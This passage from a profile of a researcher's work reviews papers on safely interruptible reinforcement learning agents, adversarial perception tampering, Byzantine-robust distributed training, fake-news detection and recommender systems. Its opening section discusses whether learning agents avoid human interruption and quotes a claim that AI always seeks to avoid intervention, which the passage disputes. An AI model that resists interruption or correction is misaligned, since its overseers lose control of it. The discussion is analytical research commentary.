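He was right about the number of robots and, within the model, about the type of interruption, since the theorems cover any number of agents and any imposed actions. The claim about complexity goes well beyond what he and his co-authors had proved. They assume that

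- there are finitely many states and actions, and every agent sees the full state;
- the agents can get from any state to any other, so nothing they do is irreversible;
- each agent stores its Q-values in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each state and action;
- independent learners receive a truthful signal about every interruption.

A Terminator would break most of these. It would meet new situations, much of what it did would be irreversible, and it would presumably try to predict what people were about to do. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that agents that anticipate others' strategies need a broader definition, because interruptions would affect these agents' predictions and therefore their choices.

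The signal is a problem even for ordinary cars because, as one reviewer noted, those of different brands may not exchange information. The published paper acknowledges that they would need common rules for communicating. The signal also has to be truthful, which is odd given Maurer's work on Byzantine fault tolerance. A single Byzantine car that reported an interruption at every step would make all the others discard all their data.

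The paper contains no experiments. A reviewer asked for at least some artificial ones, and asked what prevented replacing the lookup tables with function approximation, which most applications need. In their conclusion, the authors say that a neural network, which estimates values for many states at once, might fit too closely to the states that interruptions push agents into. They suggest training it more often on experience from long after the last interruption, but they did not test this. Today's agents built on large language models do not choose their actions from a table of Q-values, so the theorems don't show whether those agents would accept an interruption.

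El Mhamdi was more cautious than Maurer in the same press release. He said reinforcement learning without human supervision would be unsafe for the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion. He would train the system in a simulation first, then install it with little exploration left.

Guerraoui made a broader claim, that "AI will always seek to avoid human intervention". Maurer did not say this, and their paper contradicts it. A single Q-learning agent that explores enough does not learn to avoid interruptions, and one purpose of the paper was to find groups of agents for which something similar is true.

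### Two papers from 2018

Maurer then helped supervise a master's project at EPFL by Henrik Åslund, whose 2018 thesis, *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, lists him as an adviser. In the preprint of the same name, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) add an adversary who can tamper with what the agent perceives. For example, someone could send a self-driving car false traffic reports that lead it down a forest road and into an ambush. A car that always takes the apparently fastest route is easy to trap. Sometimes picking another route at random makes it harder to trap, but also makes it late more often. The random choices must not include driving off a cliff, so Åslund and colleagues rank the actions by Q-value and let the probability of the lowest-ranked ones fall to zero. They call an agent virtuously safe if it combines this kind of resilience with safe exploration and dynamic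 safe interruptibility. The main weakness is that their guarantees about learning and avoiding unsafe actions assume the adversary has not yet started tampering. Once the car mistakes one place for another, its ranking may put a dangerous action first. This paper has no experiments either, and Åslund and colleagues labelled it work in progress.

The other paper, *Removing Algorithmic Discrimination (With Minimal Individual Error)* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2018), is about fairness. It starts from an existing score, such as an estimate of someone's risk of reoffending, that is higher on average for one group than for another. The aim is to give both groups the same average while keeping the largest change to any individual's score as small as possible. For two groups, the exact solution is to subtract k points from the score of everyone whose profile is more common in the higher-scoring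 group and add k points to everyone else's. Here k is the gap between the averages divided by A, which measures how much the groups' profiles differ, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no profile in common). With a gap of 6 points, k is 3 if A = 2, but 10 if A = 0.6. For more than two groups, the paper gives approximate solutions using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. It leaves open whether anyone should make such a correction. Because the correction depends on a person's profile and not on their actual group, a member of the lower-scoring group whose profile is typical of the other group would lose points too.

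## What has he worked on since moving to Morocco?

Since moving to UM6P, Maurer has worked mainly on how to train a model on many machines when some are malicious or slow, and on how recommender systems affect their users.

The university is in Ben Guerir, near Marrakech. According to UM6P's *Programme de formation* (2022), its School of Computer Science offers a five-year engineering degree, executive master's courses and a doctoral programme, and its partners include EPFL, MIT and Columbia. Guerraoui helped build the EPFL partnership. In an interview with ACM (2025), he recalled meeting the presidents of UM6P and OCP, Morocco's biggest company, who helped launch conferences, exchange programmes and new degrees. He now heads the advisory board of UM6P's College of Computing.

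### Why the server should not take the average

When many machines, called workers, train one model, each sends a server an update (a list with one number for each parameter) based on a random sample of the data. If all the workers are honest, the server should average the updates, because their random errors partly cancel out.

But one Byzantine worker can ruin the average. If four workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and −100 for some parameter, the average is −24.25, while the median is 0.95.

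The median has its own weakness when there are many parameters. Suppose three honest workers send (1, 5), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The median of the first numbers is 2 and the median of the second numbers is 3, so the server would use (2, 3), which no worker sent. Mixing workers' updates this way loses information about how the parameters should change together, which can make training less accurate even when every worker is honest.

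### Aksel

*AKSEL*, a paper by Boussetta, El-Mhamdi and colleagues for the OPODIS 2020 conference, uses the median only to decide which workers to trust. Amine Boussetta, the first author, and Maurer were at UM6P, and the other three authors were at EPFL. The recording of the conference talk, *Blockchain and BFT*, is labelled "Best Student Paper Award".

Their aggregation rule has three steps:

1. The server finds the median for each parameter separately.
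2. It measures how far each worker's whole update is from that list of medians, by adding up the squared differences.
3. It finds the median of these distances, discards every update that is further away, and averages the rest.

If a fifth worker joins the example above and sends 1.2, the median becomes 1.0. The distances from the median, before squaring, are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 101, so the server keeps 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, which average 1.0. The rule discards one honest update (1.2) along with the false one. The operator does not need to know how many workers are Byzantine, which is useful because some other rules fail badly if the operator guesses too low.

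The name is a joke. Aksel was a seventh-century Amazigh leader who resisted the conquest of North Africa while making alliances with the Byzantines.

The table compares Aksel with some earlier rules, using the limits that Boussetta and colleagues give. Krum, which Guerraoui and El Mhamdi helped develop, chooses the update closest to its neighbours. Bulyan, which they also helped develop, selects several updates this way and then combines them with a variant of the trimmed mean.

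| Rule | Byzantine workers tolerated out of 25 | Server's computing time if the number of workers doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | Doubles |
| Median of each parameter | 12 | Doubles |
| Krum | 11 | Quadruples |
| Bulyan | 5 | At least quadruples |
| Aksel | 12 | Doubles |

No rule can tolerate more than 12 faulty workers out of 25, since 13 would be a majority. Boussetta and colleagues write that the earlier rules that keep whole updates have limits far from optimal. This is fair for Bulyan, but Krum tolerates 11, only one fewer than the maximum. Aksel's clearer advantage over Krum is speed, because the server does not have to compare every pair of updates.

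They also prove a limit on the error. Let n be the number of workers and f the number of Byzantine ones. The expected squared error of the combined update is at most C times the limit they assume for a single honest worker's squared error, where

C = 4 + 12⌈n/2⌉(n − f) / (n − ⌈n/2⌉ − f + 1)²

and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. The paper presents this limit as independent of the number of workers. That is true if the Byzantine share stays fixed below one half. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, for example, C stays below 60 however many workers there are. But it rises steeply near one half. With 25 workers, C is about 53 if five are Byzantine, 550 if 11 are, and 2,032 if 12 are. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error is usually much smaller. If the honest updates follow a normal distribution, Boussetta and colleagues can prove a much better limit, which grows only logarithmically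 with the number of workers.

The guarantee also requires the true update to be large compared with the random noise in the workers' estimates. This is a problem for their proof that training eventually settles down, because the true update shrinks towards zero as training settles. The noise would have to shrink too, but estimates from random samples of data usually keep some noise.

The experiments used standard image-recognition tasks:

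- **No Byzantine workers.** On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Aksel did as well as plain averaging with 51 workers. Rules that take a separate median for each parameter did worse.
- **Five Byzantine workers out of 25.** On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the attackers sent false updates close enough to the average to look normal. Aksel was the only rule tested with which training succeeded.
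- **Eleven Byzantine workers out of 25.** Against a different attack on CIFAR-10, which tries to turn the combined update away from the right direction, Aksel kept what the authors consider a decent accuracy.

The second result is the most impressive because the attack was designed to get past rules that detect outliers. But it covers only one dataset and one attack, and an attacker who knew the server was using Aksel might do better.

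### Can more workers cancel out the Byzantine ones?

When all workers are honest, plain averaging can make the error as small as you like if you add enough workers. Maurer asked whether this could still be true if a fixed share of the workers, say 20%, were Byzantine.

The median does not have this property. Suppose that 200 workers out of 1,000 send enormous numbers. The median of all 1,000 is then roughly the 500th smallest of the 800 numbers from honest workers, which for a normal distribution is too high by about 0.32 standard deviations. With a million workers, 200,000 of them Byzantine, the error would be the same.

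Maurer (2021), in *Arbitrarily Accurate Aggregation Scheme for Byzantine SGD*, proposed a rule called Compass that solves this in theory. It combines averaging with the old idea of giving several machines the same job and taking a vote. With 10,000 workers, it works like this:

1. The server divides the workers at random into 100 groups of 100.
2. It gives each group its own random sample of the data. Every worker in a group uses the same sample, so all the honest ones should get exactly the same answer.
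3. It accepts an answer from a group if more than half of the members sent it. Otherwise it counts the group's answer as zero.
4. It averages the 100 group answers, and cuts off any number in the result that is above 10 or below −10.

In general, there are N groups of N workers, and the cut-off is √N. The server makes new groups at every step, so an attacker cannot gain by choosing which machines to take over. This improves on Maurer's early grid protocols, where taking over two neighbouring nodes could be enough.

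As N grows, Byzantine workers become very unlikely to control any group. If 2,000 of the 10,000 workers are Byzantine, the chance is less than one in ten million. However, Byzantine workers that did control a group could send an arbitrarily large number, so even a tiny chance could make the expected error large. The cut-off prevents this by limiting the damage to each parameter to roughly √N. Maurer proves that, once N is large enough, the chance that Byzantine workers control at least one group is below 3/N. The expected damage to each parameter is therefore at most about 3/√N, which approaches zero as N grows. The proof works for any fixed Byzantine share below one half.

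The drawback is a great deal of repeated work. The 10,000 workers produce only 100 different estimates, so even if every worker is honest, the random error is ten times as large as with plain averaging. Compass is also unreliable with few workers. With 25 workers in five groups of five, five Byzantine workers have about a 19% chance of controlling one of the groups at any given step.

Maurer acknowledges that Compass may be slow in practice. For his simulations, he replaced the final average with a median and called the result CompMed. A fifth of the workers were Byzantine and all sent 100,000, while the honest updates followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With the ordinary median, the average squared error levelled off at about 0.12. With CompMed, it fell towards zero, almost as if there were no Byzantine workers.

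The two graphs are easy to misread, though, because the median's goes up to 50 workers and CompMed's goes up to 50 groups, or 2,500 workers. With 49 workers, CompMed would have only seven groups and a squared error of at least 0.2, so the ordinary median would be better. By a rough calculation, CompMed would become more accurate than the median at about 200 workers. This does not affect the theorem, which is about what happens as the number of workers grows without limit, and Maurer describes the paper as mostly theoretical. He left open how fast the error could be made to fall.

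Compass also needs every worker to have access to the whole dataset, so that members of a group can work on the same sample. Maurer considers this reasonable because storage is cheap. Compass would suit a public dataset, but not hospital records or the messages on people's phones, where many machines are often used so that the data can stay where they are. If workers hold different data, an honest worker with unusual data can look like a Byzantine one. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model in that case. Phones may also cause a problem because different processors can round numbers slightly differently, and Maurer's vote counts two answers as the same only if they are identical.

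### Letting slow devices take part

Aksel and Compass both treat a missing update as a list of zeros, so an honest phone that is too slow has the same effect as one that has crashed.

Many systems exclude slow devices, which also excludes their data. If people with older phones tend to write in a particular dialect, for example, a predictive keyboard trained without their data will be worse at that dialect. *Democratizing Machine Learning* (Boubouh, Boussetta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called HGO that adjusts the amount of work in each step to what a device can manage. The paper's keywords include coordinate descent, a technique that updates only some of the parameters at a time, so a slow phone can presumably contribute part of an update. Maurer's co-authors included Nirupam Gupta and Rafael Pinot, both former postdocs of Guerraoui.

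HGO can tolerate some Byzantine devices if the server combines it with a robust aggregation rule. But Boubouh and colleagues prove a trade-off between how many it can tolerate and how much the devices differ in power. This makes sense if only the stronger devices can do certain parts of the work, because a few Byzantine devices could then be a majority of those doing them. The team's experiments on classification tasks supported including slow devices when the participants hold different data.

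In *ARGO*, Boubouh, Boussetta and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to devices that come and go, such as phones that lose their connection or run out of battery. They prove that training converges however the data is divided. For strongly convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, convergence is linear, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Convergence is slower for non-convex problems, which include most neural networks. In their tests, ARGO was faster and more accurate than standard training. They see it as mainly useful when a model has too many parameters for mobile devices to train in the usual way.

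Maurer and Karim Boubouh, first author on both papers, also worked with Guerraoui, Robert Basmadjian and Omid Ardakanian on models of how homes heat up and cool down. Some of these use peer-to-peer learning, where devices train a model together without a central server. EPFL lists two 2023 journal articles from this project, one on smart thermostats and one on personalised heating models, that are missing from dblp, so the count of 45 publications given earlier is slightly too low.

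### Fake news and who shares it

Maurer's interest in what people see online began before the move. In 2018 he, Guerraoui, Oana Balmau and three others wrote a preprint on limiting fake news by estimating how trustworthy each user is. In 2019 they published *The Fake News Vaccine*, about a "content-agnostic" system, which does not judge a story by its content.

Who shares a story can be useful evidence of whether it is false. Suppose half of all new stories are false, and a certain user shares false stories three times as often as true ones. If this user shares a story, the chance that it is false rises from 50% to 75%. If a second user with the same habits shares it independently, the chance rises to 90%. An approach like this can work in any language, and rewording a false story would not help it avoid detection. But people often share things because their friends did, so the second share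 may add much less evidence than the calculation assumes. A true story could also look false if it first became popular among people who usually share rumours.

Maurer returned to the subject in 2022 with Guerraoui, Anne-Marie Kermarrec and Nawfal Abbassi Saber. Their paper, *G-Fake*, is about detecting false stories from how people share them.

### What should a recommender system recommend?

Most of Maurer's later work on recommendation is with Mohamed Lechiakh. dblp lists their first joint paper, on a system called FEBR, as a 2021 preprint and a 2022 conference paper. FEBR is designed to recommend content that is beneficial as well as personalised by learning from experts' choices. A system that learns only from clicks or viewing time may recommend a misleading health video because many people watch it to the end, whereas a doctor would probably not choose it. Deciding who counts as an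 expert is difficult, however, especially on political or moral questions.

They then turned to polarization, working with Zakaria El-Moutaouakkil. Their 2022 paper is about balancing safety and accuracy in personalised recommendations. The two can conflict because the video someone is most likely to watch next may be another one that supports the same political side. A 2024 article in *Information Processing & Management* is about reducing polarization over the long term, when the system keeps adapting to the user's responses.

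In *Volition Learning: What Would You Prefer to Prefer?* (2023), Lechiakh and Maurer considered a different problem with learning from behaviour. Someone may watch celebrity gossip every evening but wish they preferred documentaries, and their viewing history doesn't record that wish. Asking people what they would like to prefer could help, but they might give the answer that makes them look good and then be annoyed by the recommendations.

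Lechiakh and Maurer also worked with Mohammed Lahsaini on a 2024 preprint that audits health-related recommendations, using abortion videos on YouTube as a case study. The audit examines what an existing platform recommends, while FEBR and the work on polarization aim to design better systems.

Maurer also co-wrote a 2021 paper with 15 others on Tournesol, a project to build a large and secure database of human judgments. He is listed eleventh, so he was probably not one of the main authors. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, who had worked with him on algorithmic discrimination, is first, and El Mhamdi is last.
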